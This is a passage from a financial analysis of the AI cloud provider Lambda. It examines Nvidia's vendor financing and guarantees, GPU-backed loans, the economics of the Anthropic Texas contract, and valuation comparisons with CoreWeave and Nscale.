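Borrowing makes the effect larger. If a bank lends Lambda three dollars for each dollar of equity, the same investment produces four dollars of chip sales. If Nvidia guarantees a loan instead, the bank supplies the money and Nvidia pays only if the borrower can't.

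When Nvidia rents back chips it has sold, it records the sale and the rent at different times. It normally counts the sale when it delivers the chips, but spreads the rent expense over four years. For the 18,000 GPUs, it might have reported several hundred million dollars of sales at the start and then $375 million of costs in each year that followed.

Nvidia also helps customers by letting them pay later. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, found that Nvidia's customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay, up from 45, and owed it $63 billion in July. At that quarter's rate of sales, the extra 15 days amount to about $16 billion of short-term credit. The $16 billion covers all of Nvidia's customers, including hyperscalers that could easily have paid sooner.

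Dina wrote in August that almost every company Nvidia invests in spends much of the money on Nvidia hardware, and called Lambda "a clean example of the structure rather than an outlier within it." That was a fair description of Lambda in 2025, when Nvidia was both a shareholder and Lambda's largest customer. It fits less well now that most of Lambda's orders come from Anthropic.

### Are the final customers real?

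Lambda rents out the chips it buys from Nvidia. If its customers pay with money earned from their own users, the demand is real, and Nvidia's investment has only allowed the sale to happen sooner. Dina says this is why investors have mostly accepted the arrangements, and adds that the disagreement is about how much of the demand is real.

Lambda's known customers do well on this test. Microsoft and Hudson River Trading have large incomes and don't need Nvidia's money. Anthropic also has large revenue, but it isn't entirely independent of Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. The full $10 billion would cover less than 30 percent of the Lambda contract, and Anthropic has since raised about eight times as much in its IPO.

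It is harder to tell how much of Anthropic's spending on computing its users pay for. Computing already takes most of its revenue, so some of the money it pays Lambda may come from shareholders betting on future growth. That is still outside money, but it could stop much more suddenly than payments from users.

Defenders of Nvidia also argue that its support is small compared with its sales. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the three months to 25 October. It has invested or agreed to invest about $7 billion in AI cloud companies, which is less than 7 percent of that quarter's data center revenue. That money could have paid for only a small fraction of the chips, even with the borrowing it made possible.

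Most of Nvidia's data center revenue also comes from hyperscalers, which need little help. They accounted for $60.1 billion of the latest quarter, and AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to hyperscalers grew 23 percent from $49 billion in the July quarter, and sales to the others grew 19 percent from about $40 billion (Fortune, 2026). If Nvidia's financing were the main source of its growth, sales to the second group should have grown faster. They did in the July quarter, by 25 percent against 13 percent for hyperscalers, so one quarter is not conclusive.

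The argument that these deals are small relative to Nvidia's size is much weaker once it includes the $118 billion of guarantees. That is about a quarter of Nvidia's annualized revenue of $463 billion, based on $115.8 billion in its latest quarter. Even a few hundred million dollars of rent, which hardly matters to Nvidia, could decide whether Lambda can expand.

### The telecom lenders of 2000

The usual historical comparison is with the companies that sold telephone and internet equipment during the boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, the largest American one, lent money to young telecom companies so that they could buy its products. By late 2000 it had promised customers roughly $8 billion in loans and guarantees, equal to about a quarter of its annual sales. One customer, WinStar, was building wireless networks for businesses and had a credit agreement with Lucent for up to $2 billion.

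WinStar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and many similar companies failed at about the same time. Lucent lost these customers and money it had lent them. Its annual sales, excluding the businesses it spun off, fell from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002.

Nvidia's guarantees are now about as large relative to its sales as Lucent's promises were, and they carry the same kind of risk. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, Nvidia would have to pay on its guarantees just as its chip sales dropped and its shares in customers lost value. Used GPUs from failed neoclouds would also compete with its new ones.

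But Nvidia could absorb the losses much more easily. Lucent earned only a little over $1 billion in 2000, so its promises equaled several years of profit. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in the latest quarter, so two such quarters would more than cover every guarantee. Most of the guarantees have not yet taken effect, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that OpenAI's will do so only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. However, Nvidia's profits depend on the same demand, so in a severe downturn they would shrink before the last guarantee came due.

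Telecom companies laid far more cable than their customers needed, and much of it went unused for years. GPUs, by contrast, are scarce in 2026, and even six-year-old A100s still have customers. But unused cable could stay useful for a decade until demand caught up, while a GPU left idle that long would lose most of its value.

### What would have to be true of Lambda?

The charge would apply to Lambda only if it could not have bought the chips without Nvidia's money or credit, and if the end customers could not pay to use them without that money or credit either.

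The Texas contract probably meets the first condition, because it reportedly depends on Nvidia's lease. Without the lease, Lambda might have won a smaller contract or none. Lambda's agreement with Microsoft is different, because a lender would accept Microsoft's promise to pay without Nvidia's support.

The second condition does not hold now, because Anthropic can pay from its own revenue and the money it raised in its IPO. The charge would become true of Lambda if Anthropic's growth stalled and it could make its payments only with new money from Nvidia, or if Nvidia had to rent the Texas chips itself to keep Lambda solvent. In either case, Nvidia's sales to Lambda would have depended on Nvidia paying for them. Nvidia's help makes Lambda's business larger than it could be alone, and it increases what Lambda would lose if Anthropic left.

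## How does Lambda pay for the chips, and why does it need shareholders' money?

Lambda pays for its chips with loans and shareholders' money. In 2026 it arranged at least $2.7 billion of new loans, mostly from lenders who expect to be repaid from particular customers' payments. That is about a fifth of the cost of equipment for the Texas site, using a low estimate, and Lambda had announced no loan for that site by 5 December.

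### How a GPU-backed loan works

A GPU-backed loan starts with a customer contract. Suppose a customer agrees to pay $40 million a year for five years to rent GPUs that cost $100 million, including servers and networking. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of rent to purchase price is realistic.

Lambda then sets up a special-purpose company, a separate legal entity that holds only the chips, the contract and the loan. Lenders provide $80 million, Lambda puts in the other $20 million, and the special-purpose company buys the chips. Lambda's staff install and run them.

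The customer pays the special-purpose company rather than Lambda. About $10 million a year goes first to space, electricity and repairs, because the customer would stop paying if the machines stopped running. The lenders have first claim on the rest. At 7 percent interest, four equal annual payments of $23.6 million would repay them, leaving Lambda $6.4 million a year. In the fifth year, with the loan repaid, Lambda would receive all of the $30 million left after running costs. It could then rent the chips out again or sell them.

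Lambda receives more than half of its income from the contract in that last year, after it has repaid the lenders. If the chips are worth little by then, Lambda alone bears the loss.

*How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares this with how banks finance power plants. A utility commits to buying the electricity, its payments repay the loan, and the plant serves as collateral. GPUs are weaker collateral because they lose value much faster, so the loans have to be shorter.

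Some lenders accept more risk. In August 2026, CoreWeave closed a $2.6 billion loan that runs for about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In the loan's last two years, the lenders may depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for used chips.

### Why the customer's credit matters more than Lambda's

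Lambda lost money in 2025, but the rating agency Moody's gave its August 2026 loan a Baa2, the second-lowest investment-grade rating.

The special-purpose company makes this possible because, if Lambda went bankrupt, its other creditors would normally have no claim on that company's chips. The customer would also still owe rent as long as somebody kept the machines running, so the lenders mainly need to know whether the customer will pay. According to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026), a loan for chips that Microsoft will rent is borrowing against Microsoft's willingness to keep paying rather than against Lambda's own revenue.

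The ratings on Lambda's loans also depend on its ability to install the chips and get them working, because a take-or-pay contract binds the customer only if that happens. Moody's has long given Microsoft its highest rating, Aaa, and it also rates Nvidia well above Baa2. If only the customer's credit mattered, Lambda's loans would have ratings close to theirs.

A special-purpose company doesn't guarantee a good rating either. WULF Compute, which owns data centers in New York and leases them to AI tenants, received a first rating of Ba2 from Moody's, which is below investment grade. In *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, Moody's lists what it examined, including how predictable the contracted payments were and how well the contracts protected them.

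### Lambda's loans so far

In April 2024 Lambda announced its first large GPU-backed loan, a special-purpose financing of up to $500 million led by the Australian bank Macquarie with Industrial Development Funding, an American investment adviser. The loan paid for GPUs that customers rented on demand. Mitesh Agrawal, then Lambda's chief operating officer, said the financing would spare startups "expensive multi-year contracts." Because the loan had no long customer contracts behind it, the lenders carried the risk of falling rents. The large loans Lambda has since announced for particular groups of chips are all backed by customer contracts.

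Lambda also has a more general credit facility. It began at $275 million in August 2025, with JPMorgan as the lead bank and Citi, MUFG and Crédit Agricole among the other lenders (Lambda, 2025). In May 2026 Lambda enlarged it to $1 billion. Lambda (2026) said this would reduce its average cost of capital, but did not publish the interest rate.

Davis Polk's *Lambda $1 billion senior secured credit facility*, a note by Lambda's lawyers, breaks down the increase:

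- $100 million is an ordinary term loan, which Lambda repays on a schedule.
- $300 million is a delayed-draw loan, which it can take in stages.
- $327.5 million is extra revolving credit, which it can borrow, repay and borrow again.

These add up to $727.5 million, so $272.5 million of the original facility remained, perhaps because Lambda had repaid a little. Lambda itself is the borrower and can use the money for general expenses as well as GPUs. This facility therefore depends more on Lambda's own credit than the loans tied to one customer do.

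#### Why the August loan has two sizes

Press reports give the August 2026 loan as $917 million, and Lambda gives it as $926 million. Both figures refer to the same loan, since the purpose, lead bank and repayment date match. *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor* (Dina, 2026), citing a Bloomberg story, reported that Morgan Stanley began offering the loan to investors at $917 million on 10 August. Two days later, Lambda (2026) announced final terms of $926 million.

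Investors had asked for nearly $2 billion of the loan before the formal sale began, so Lambda could get better terms. CFi.CN's *英伟达AI云伙伴Lambda发行逾9亿杠杆贷款* (2026) reports that the loan was first offered at an interest rate of up to 3.75 percentage points above SOFR, the benchmark rate, and a price of 99 cents per dollar of debt. The final terms were 3 points above SOFR and 99.5 cents. If SOFR stayed at 4 percent and Lambda repaid in equal monthly installments, the lower margin would save it about $16 million by the end of 2030.

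The lower rate may also explain the extra $9 million. When less of a customer's payments goes to interest, the same payments can repay a larger loan. On these assumptions, the cut would have let Lambda borrow about $15 million more without increasing the installments. Lambda has not given a reason for the change.

Lambda's announcements describe the customer only as "investment-grade." Dina's source names Nvidia as the customer, and CFi.CN's *Lambda获10亿债务融资购英伟达AI芯片租给微软* (2026) adds that the chips are GB300s. It is unclear whether the chips are part of the $1.5 billion rental agreement of 2025 or a newer one. The borrowers are Lambda Compute II LLC and Lambda Cloud Canada Inc., which suggests some of the equipment may be in Canada.

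The loan also has a penalty for early repayment. Without the penalty, Lambda would have good reason to replace the loan with a cheaper one if interest rates fell, and the investors would lose the income they expected.

#### One loan for Microsoft's chips, or two?

On 28 August Bloomberg reported that Lambda had raised about $1 billion through a private placement, a sale of debt to a small group of professional investors. JPMorgan arranged the sale so that Lambda could pay for chips that Microsoft will rent. According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg's sources described the debt as short-dated, and JPMorgan declined to comment.

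On 1 October Lambda closed a $1.008 billion loan at a fixed interest rate of 6.78 percent. Global Data Center Hub says Lambda marketed it to insurance companies and other fixed-income investors. Moody's rated the loan Baa1, one step higher than the August loan, and Morningstar DBRS rated it A (low). The loan will pay for three groups of GPUs for two investment-grade customers, whom Lambda has not named.

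These are probably the same loan. The sizes match, insurers often buy private placements, and a deal reported in late August could easily close in October. Michel Combes also called the October loan the third new credit market Lambda had opened in 18 months. The 2025 bank facility and the August loan would be the first two, so a separate private placement would not fit his count. One reason for doubt is that Bloomberg's report mentioned only one customer.

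| Date | Amount | Arranger or lead lender | What backs it | Interest rate | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | up to $500 million | Macquarie | GPUs rented on demand | – | – |
| August 2025 | $275 million | JPMorgan | first claim on Lambda's assets | – | – |
| May 2026 | $1 billion, including the 2025 facility | JPMorgan | first claim on Lambda's assets | – | – |
| August 2026 | $926 million, due by the end of 2030 | Morgan Stanley | GPUs and a contract with Nvidia | SOFR plus 3 points | Baa2 |
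| Reported in August 2026 | about $1 billion | JPMorgan | Microsoft's payments | – | – |
| October 2026 | $1.008 billion | – | GPUs and contracts with two customers | 6.78 percent, fixed | Baa1 |

The 2026 facilities total about $2.9 billion, counting the last two as one loan and including what remained of the 2025 facility. If Lambda drew all of it at 7 percent, it would pay about $205 million a year in interest, or about 14 percent of the revenue it expects for 2026, though the new chips would also bring in revenue.

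### What would it cost to equip the Texas site?

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure will soon cost $80 billion to $100 billion to build. At that price, 350 MW would cost $28 billion to $35 billion.

Lambda would not pay for all of it, because Hut 8 is paying for the buildings. Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of notes for the project in June, when it had leased only the first 352 MW. If construction for each lease costs roughly that much, the equipment would cost $24 billion to $31 billion, based on Huang's range.

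Other estimates are much lower. At the $37.40 per watt that Nishball and colleagues give for GB300 systems, the equipment would cost about $13 billion. Colette Kress's estimate for the Ohio campus implies $12 billion to $17 billion for Nvidia's part of it. The difference may be partly due to timing. Huang was talking about future systems, and chips bought for a site that opens in late 2027 or 2028 will probably be newer and more expensive than the GB300. His total may also include power supply and other costs that the lower estimates leave out.

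The $35 billion contract is what Anthropic will pay over six years for a working service, including electricity, staff, interest and Lambda's profit, so its value differs from the cost of the site. Deutscher divided the contract's value by Huang's cost per gigawatt and concluded that Anthropic was buying 350 to 437 MW. That range happens to include the site's reported size, but the method would give a wrong answer for any contract of a different length. If Anthropic had signed for three years at the same annual price, the method would have given half the capacity for the same building.

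Based on Huang's figures, the $35 billion contract appears only just enough to pay for the site, and the $4 billion round would cover 11 to 14 percent of the cost. This comparison makes the contract look better than it is by leaving out running costs and interest. It also leaves out whatever the chips can earn after six years. Lambda has not said that it will spend the $4 billion in Texas.

### Could the contract repay the loan?

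The calculation below uses the following assumptions:

- Anthropic pays $5.8 billion a year for six years.
- Lenders fund 80 percent of the equipment at 8 percent interest, and Lambda repays them in five equal annual payments. The rate is higher than on Lambda's other recent loans because Anthropic reportedly lacked an investment-grade rating when it signed.
- Rent costs $650 million a year and electricity $320 million, if the computers draw 70 percent of their 350 MW on average at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour.
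- Operations cost 3.5 percent of the equipment's price each year.

Coverage is the cash left after a year's running costs, divided by that year's loan payment. At 1.0, the contract brings in just enough to cover both. Lenders to projects with contracted income usually want more, often 1.2 to 1.4.

| Cost of equipment | Loan | Paid by Lambda | Cash left each year | Loan payment each year | Coverage |
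|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 billion | $10.4 billion | $2.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 1.7 |
| $17 billion | $13.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $4.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.2 |
| $24 billion | $19.2 billion | $4.8 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.8 billion | 0.8 |
| $31 billion | $24.8 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.7 billion | $6.2 billion | 0.6 |

If the equipment costs $13 billion, Anthropic's payments could fall by about 30 percent and still cover the loan. At $17 billion, they could fall by only 14 percent. Above about $20.5 billion, even the full payments would not cover the loan.

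So Huang's range probably doesn't apply to this site. Nscale is charging Anthropic about the same per megawatt, and two suppliers are unlikely to have agreed to prices that left them unable to repay their lenders. But the lowest estimate may be too low. At $13 billion, Lambda would recover its own $2.6 billion in about a year and a half, which seems generous for a contract that competitors would have wanted. The true cost may be somewhere in between, or Nvidia may be taking some of the profit in return for its lease.

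The interest rate affects the annual payment much less than equipment costs do. In the first two cases, one more percentage point would add $70 million to $90 million, while $4 billion more in equipment costs would add $800 million.

#### Why there is no Texas loan yet

Lambda may not need the money yet, because the first hall will not open before the third quarter of 2027. It would also have trouble borrowing against the contract as it stands, because Anthropic can cancel it, which makes the promised payments poor security for a loan. The October loan is unlikely to be for Texas, since both customers behind it are investment-grade.

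Size is another difficulty, since even a $10.4 billion loan would be about ten times as large as any Lambda has taken. But such loans are possible. CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion in March 2026 against GPUs and a customer contract with an A3 rating from Moody's. Lambda could also split the borrowing into several loans, one for each data hall. If lenders still doubted Anthropic's credit, Nvidia could promise to rent the chips itself, though it has not announced such a promise for Texas.

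### What happens if a customer stops paying?

If the customer for the $100 million of chips in the earlier example fails after two years, the special-purpose company still owes its lenders about $43 million. Lambda has recovered $12.8 million of the $20 million it put in.

The best outcome is a new customer. If the new customer pays 30 percent less than the old one, $18 million a year would remain after running costs. That is less than the agreed payment of $23.6 million, but it would repay the lenders in about 2.7 years instead of two, if they were willing to wait. Lambda would receive nothing until then.

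If nobody wants to rent the chips, the lenders can take and sell them. They would need to get 43 percent of the original price to recover their money. IntuitionLabs found used H100s selling for 15 to 55 percent of their late-2023 price, so a sale might or might not repay the lenders. If the chips sold for 25 percent, the lenders would lose about $18 million, and Lambda would lose the $7.2 million it had not yet recovered. Both could claim damages from the failed customer, but they would have to wait alongside its other creditors.

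Lambda would lose more only if it has guaranteed the special-purpose company's debt, and it has not said whether it guaranteed the August loan. Without a guarantee, it could hand over the chips and owe nothing more, though its next loan would be more expensive. Lambda itself is the borrower on the $1 billion facility, so a default there would threaten the whole company.

Lenders limit their losses in several ways. The most important is probably requiring repayment from the start, so that the debt falls as the chips lose value. In the October loan, lenders also advance money only as each group of GPUs goes into service, so they never lend against chips that are waiting for power. Such loans commonly also require a cash reserve and stop payments to the owner when coverage falls below an agreed level, but the published terms of Lambda's loans mention neither.

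Lenders also need to be sure that nobody else has a claim on the same chips. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, warned that deals in which chipmakers own shares in their customers are poorly disclosed, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times," as quoted by Dina. Lambda's August lenders have a first claim on the chips they paid for, and US lenders normally record such claims in a public register. There is no evidence that Lambda has pledged anything twice. But the more loans and special-purpose companies it has, the harder it will be for shareholders to see which assets are left for them.

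The more likely risk with customers such as Microsoft and Nvidia is that Lambda fails to deliver, which could free them from paying. Lambda has already missed a deadline in Texas, which gave Anthropic the option to leave its deal.

### What shareholders' money does

Lenders want shareholders to provide the 20 percent that the lenders in these examples don't fund, because shareholders then take the first losses. For the Texas site, that 20 percent would be $2.6 billion to $3.4 billion in the two cases where the contract covers the loan, which is most of a $4 billion round.

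Lambda would need much more than that while it was installing the equipment. Suppose it equips the $13 billion site in four equal stages and borrows on the terms of the October loan. It would have to pay $3.25 billion for the first stage before its lenders advanced anything. Just before the last stage went into service, Lambda would have paid for all $13 billion of equipment but received only $7.8 billion from the lenders, a gap of $5.2 billion, which is more than the whole round. Revolving credit, income from the finished stages and suppliers that let Lambda pay later could cover part of the gap, though many suppliers want deposits instead.

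Lambda can also use equity to cover delays. Payments on a loan with fixed dates are due even if the utility connects the site six months late, and lenders, unlike shareholders, could seize the chips if Lambda didn't pay. At the earlier estimate of $1,250 per GPU per month, leaving 177,000 finished GPUs without power would cost about $220 million a month in lost value and interest.

Lambda also has costs that no customer contract covers directly. It has to pay engineers and sales staff, and CFi.CN reports that Lambda has begun building its own data centers. It could borrow for these only on its own credit, at a higher interest rate.

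Dina also argues that IPO investors find it easier to value a company whose balance sheet is not mostly debt secured by chips "whose resale value nobody can confidently forecast," and that raising equity first gives them a larger cushion between the lenders' claims and their own shares.

Selling the full $4 billion of shares would give the new investors 21.6 percent of the profit from every future contract, while a lender gets nothing more once Lambda has repaid the loan. Lambda therefore has good reason to borrow as much as its contracts allow and sell shares only for the rest.

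Even that remainder would come to about $22 billion, which is 20 percent of the roughly $112 billion needed to equip the 3 gigawatts that Lambda wants by 2030, at $37.40 per watt. Profits from existing contracts could supply some of the money, and Lambda already owns some of the equipment. It would probably still have to sell more shares after this round, and a stock market listing would make that much easier.

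## How does the price compare with those of other AI cloud companies?

Compared with CoreWeave's value in June 2026, Lambda's October price was high relative to its revenue but low relative to its signed orders. Market conditions have since worsened for Lambda. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40 percent in October, presumably mostly after the Journal's report on the round. Nscale, the British neocloud that most resembles Lambda, has postponed its IPO because investors would not pay the price it wanted.

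### Five companies side by side

Nebius is a Dutch neocloud whose shares trade in New York. Crusoe is a private American company that builds data centers and rents out GPUs.

| Company | Equity value | Debt | 2026 revenue | Backlog | Latest known loss | Largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | $14.5 billion before new money (October 2026) | up to $2.9 billion (October 2026) | over $1.5 billion (forecast, August 2026) | $50 billion (September 2026) | $175 million (year to September 2025) | Anthropic, 70 percent of backlog (September 2026) |
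| CoreWeave | $64 billion (June 2026) | about $38 billion (estimate, third quarter of 2026) | $13.0–13.3 billion (forecast, November 2026) | $132.5 billion (third quarter of 2026) | $709 million (third quarter of 2026) | Microsoft, 62 percent of revenue (2024) |
| Nebius | – | – | $7–9 billion annualized by December (target, November 2025) | over $20 billion from two contracts (November 2025) | $120 million (third quarter of 2025) | Microsoft (November 2025) |
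| Nscale | $16–19 billion, suggested by investors (December 2026) | $5.5 billion (September 2026) | about $0.5 billion (estimate) | $103.4 billion (August 2026) | $1.69 billion (nine months to September 2026) | unnamed, 52 percent of revenue (first half of 2026) |
| Crusoe | $30.9 billion (2026 round) | – | – | – | – | – |

CoreWeave's forecast, backlog and loss come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). The debt figure is an estimate based on the $846 million of net interest CoreWeave paid in the quarter, or $3.4 billion a year. At an average interest rate of 9 percent, the debt would be about $38 billion, compared with $42 billion at 8 percent and $34 billion at 10 percent. The debt could be higher still, because accountants leave some of the interest on data centers under construction out of the net interest figure.

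The estimate for Nscale assumes that its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 equals its third-quarter revenue of $167 million. The figure for Lambda's debt assumes that the company has drawn all of its 2026 loans, which it may not have done.

Nebius's figures are a year old, and the company has grown too quickly since then for a useful comparison. Its revenue target is also December 2026 revenue multiplied by 12, so revenue for the full year will be well below it.

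Crusoe raised $3.9 billion, about as much as Lambda hopes to, at a valuation of $30.9 billion, twice Lambda's. If that valuation includes the new money, Crusoe's new investors got 12.6 percent of the company, while Lambda's would get 21.6 percent if they put in the full $4 billion. Crusoe was worth a little over $10 billion in October 2025, so its value roughly tripled in about a year. The increase shows that private investors were paying a great deal for AI infrastructure in 2026, but it is little help in judging Lambda's price. Crusoe develops whole campuses, including the one OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, and as a private company it doesn't have to publish the revenue and debt figures needed to compare the two prices.

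### Why debt changes the comparison

Suppose two companies each own $10 billion of identical GPUs and take in $4 billion a year from renting them out. One has no debt, so its shares are worth $10 billion, or 2.5 times revenue. The other borrowed $7 billion to buy its chips, so its shares are worth $3 billion, or 0.75 times revenue. Taking over either business, debts included, would cost a buyer $10 billion, even though the second looks much cheaper when only the value of its shares is compared with revenue.

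Analysts compare companies by enterprise value, which is equity plus debt minus cash. For a company in the middle of a funding round, the calculation should start with the pre-money valuation, because the new investors' cash would increase equity and cash by the same amount and cancel out. Lambda hasn't published how much cash it holds, so the table below adds debt to equity without subtracting cash for any of the companies. It uses $17.5 billion for Nscale, the middle of the range investors suggested.

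| Company | Equity ÷ 2026 revenue | Equity ÷ backlog | Equity and debt ÷ 2026 revenue | Equity and debt ÷ backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 9.7 | 0.29 | 11.6 | 0.35 |
| CoreWeave, June value | 4.9 | 0.48 | 7.8 | 0.77 |
| CoreWeave, 40 percent lower | 2.9 | 0.29 | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Nscale | 37 | 0.17 | 49 | 0.22 |

Lambda's 9.7 is a maximum, since the company forecast "over" $1.5 billion. The second CoreWeave line only illustrates the effect of October's fall. It assumes CoreWeave began the month at its June value, in which case the fall would leave it worth about $38 billion.

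On equity alone, Lambda costs twice as much per dollar of revenue as CoreWeave did in June. With debt included, it costs about 1.5 times as much. Timing explains part of the remaining gap, because Lambda's August and October loans pay for chips that will earn most of their money after 2026.

Debt also explains why neocloud share prices swing so sharply. In the illustration, the combined value of CoreWeave's equity and debt falls 25 percent, from $102 billion to $76 billion. The company still owes its lenders $38 billion, so shareholders bear the whole loss and their shares fall 40 percent.

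### How stock markets have received neoclouds

CoreWeave had hoped to sell 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each in its March 2025 IPO, but it sold 37.5 million at $40, raising $1.5 billion. The shares closed their first day at $40, and by that June they had traded above $180. At the IPO price, CoreWeave's issued shares were worth about $19 billion. Its June 2026 value was about 3.4 times that, rather than the 4.5 times that Komo gives.

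By January 2026, CoreWeave's shares had fallen to half their October 2025 level. They had recovered by the summer but fell again in October 2026, a decline that trend's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026) attributes to fears of an AI bubble.

CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue was $3.66 billion, up from $1.37 billion a year earlier and above the $3.55 billion that analysts had expected. The company also raised its revenue forecast for the year, which had been $12.4 billion to $13.2 billion. Its shares rose more than 7 percent in after-hours trading, and *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) credited the results with stopping the fall. But by early December, 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年 446亿美元Anthropic合同交付面临融资考验* (2026) had described heavy selling of CoreWeave and Nebius shares during November, with both still far below their earlier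 highs.

Investors are probably more worried about the cost of meeting demand than about demand itself, given that revenue grew by 168 percent. CoreWeave lost $709 million in the quarter, compared with $110 million a year earlier, according to *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026). Interest took up 23 percent of revenue, and without it the company would have made a small profit. CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, almost three times its revenue, so its debt will keep growing.

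In *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, Dina (2026) quotes an analyst who calls CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business." Unsecured debt isn't backed by specific assets such as chips or contracts, so lenders rely on the company as a whole. While it avoids new unsecured debt, CoreWeave can raise money only by borrowing against specific assets, which is mostly how Lambda borrows, or by selling shares.

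Nebius never had an IPO as a neocloud. It is what remained of the Nasdaq-listed parent company of Yandex, the Russian search engine, after the parent sold its Russian business in 2024. But its shares fell in November along with CoreWeave's, which suggests that investors were valuing neoclouds in general lower, and not just reacting to CoreWeave's debts.

Other companies trying to list in the same months also did badly. Firmus, the Australian neocloud, withdrew its IPO in October. Anthropic, however, raised about $81 billion in its mid-November offering. Investors were still willing to buy into AI, but they preferred Anthropic to its suppliers. That is awkward for Lambda, a supplier whose main attraction would be its contract with Anthropic.

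### Nscale, the closest parallel

Nscale also rents Nvidia chips to Microsoft and Anthropic and has Nvidia as a shareholder. Its prospectus is the best available guide to what Lambda's might contain.

Nscale is very young. It took its present name in May 2024, when it separated from Arkon Energy, an Australian firm. In March 2026 it announced a $2 billion round that valued it at $14.6 billion, almost the same as Lambda's October price (Nscale, 2026). It published its prospectus on 18 September. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NSCALE files S-1 for NYSE listing, backed by 23 underwriters* (2026) described this as reopening the IPO window for AI infrastructure.

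#### Contracts and operations

Nscale had $103.4 billion of customer commitments at the end of August, twice Lambda's backlog. Agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic account for up to $88.4 billion of that, according to *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's share is a $44.6 billion contract for about 460 MW in West Virginia. The total had been $51 billion only about a month earlier, so one contract greatly increased the backlog, as at Lambda. The contracts last an average of 5.7 years, according to the news site Forkast, so they would bring in about $18 billion a year if every site opens.

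Nscale's current operations are tiny by comparison. Deutscher (2026), in *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal*, counts 25,000 GPUs in operation out of 461,000 "active and contracted." At about 2 kilowatts each, as in Lambda's GB300 racks, the working chips would use roughly 50 MW. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* puts Nscale's capacity at 831 MW, but most of that must still lack chips. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company "a puny, relatively new entrant in the neocloud race."

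Some of Nscale's other contracts have weak points. Figure AI, a humanoid robot startup, has agreed to rent up to 100,000 GPUs from Nscale, which is taking a stake in Figure as part of the deal. Nscale would then be helping to finance its own customer, much as Nvidia does.

#### Losses and debt

In the first half of 2026, Nscale lost $1.02 billion on revenue of $140.6 million. The direct cost of its services before depreciation was $189.6 million, or $1.35 for each dollar of sales, without counting the chips. A company opening new data centers pays for space and staff before customers arrive, so the ratio should improve as the data centers fill.

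EconoTimes' *Nscale Estimates Revenue at 14 Times Year-Earlier Level in IPO Filing* (2026) gives later figures, from an amendment of 12 November. For the nine months to September, Nscale estimated revenue of $307.5 million and a loss of $1.69 billion. About half of the loss came from operations, and the rest would include interest and perhaps accounting charges on its convertible notes. Nscale owed $5.52 billion and held $3.58 billion in cash. Its auditor had not reviewed these estimates, and Nscale warned that they could change.

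They are far below what Nscale told investors in the spring. According to The Information, documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for the March round forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027, assuming that a pending acquisition went through. To reach the 2026 forecast, Nscale would need almost $1.2 billion of revenue in the last three months of the year, seven times its third-quarter revenue. The 2027 forecast is more than all its current contracts would bring in annually. Lambda also forecasts $1.5 billion for 2026, but it starts from a much larger business and made its forecast in August.

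#### The project without financing

Nscale disclosed that it did not yet have committed funding to build the Anthropic site. 东方财富网 reports that the project needs at least $30 billion of debt and equity, and that Anthropic may end the contract if Nscale fails to raise the money or to open on time. The IPO was expected to raise about $3 billion, a tenth of the minimum needed.

Lambda has an easier task than Nscale because Hut 8 is paying for the building in Texas and the local utility is supplying the power. Nscale has to provide its own building and an on-site power plant. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* cites planning documents that put the full West Virginia campus at $71 billion, including $47 billion (66 percent) for chips. If the same share of the $30 billion goes on chips, Nscale will spend about $43 million per megawatt on them. At that rate,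 chips for 350 MW in Texas would cost Lambda about $15 billion, which is in the middle of the range where Anthropic's payments would comfortably cover a loan. The cost could be higher, since $30 billion is a minimum.

Nscale's experience with Microsoft shows that large customers can withdraw. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia site in March but left during the summer, which allowed Anthropic to take it. In October Microsoft also canceled a data center project in Britain, which *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) describes as a threat to Nscale's listing. A letter of intent usually isn't binding, so the first withdrawal broke no contract. But Microsoft is probably Lambda's largest source of orders outside the Anthropic contract.

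#### Has Nscale listed?

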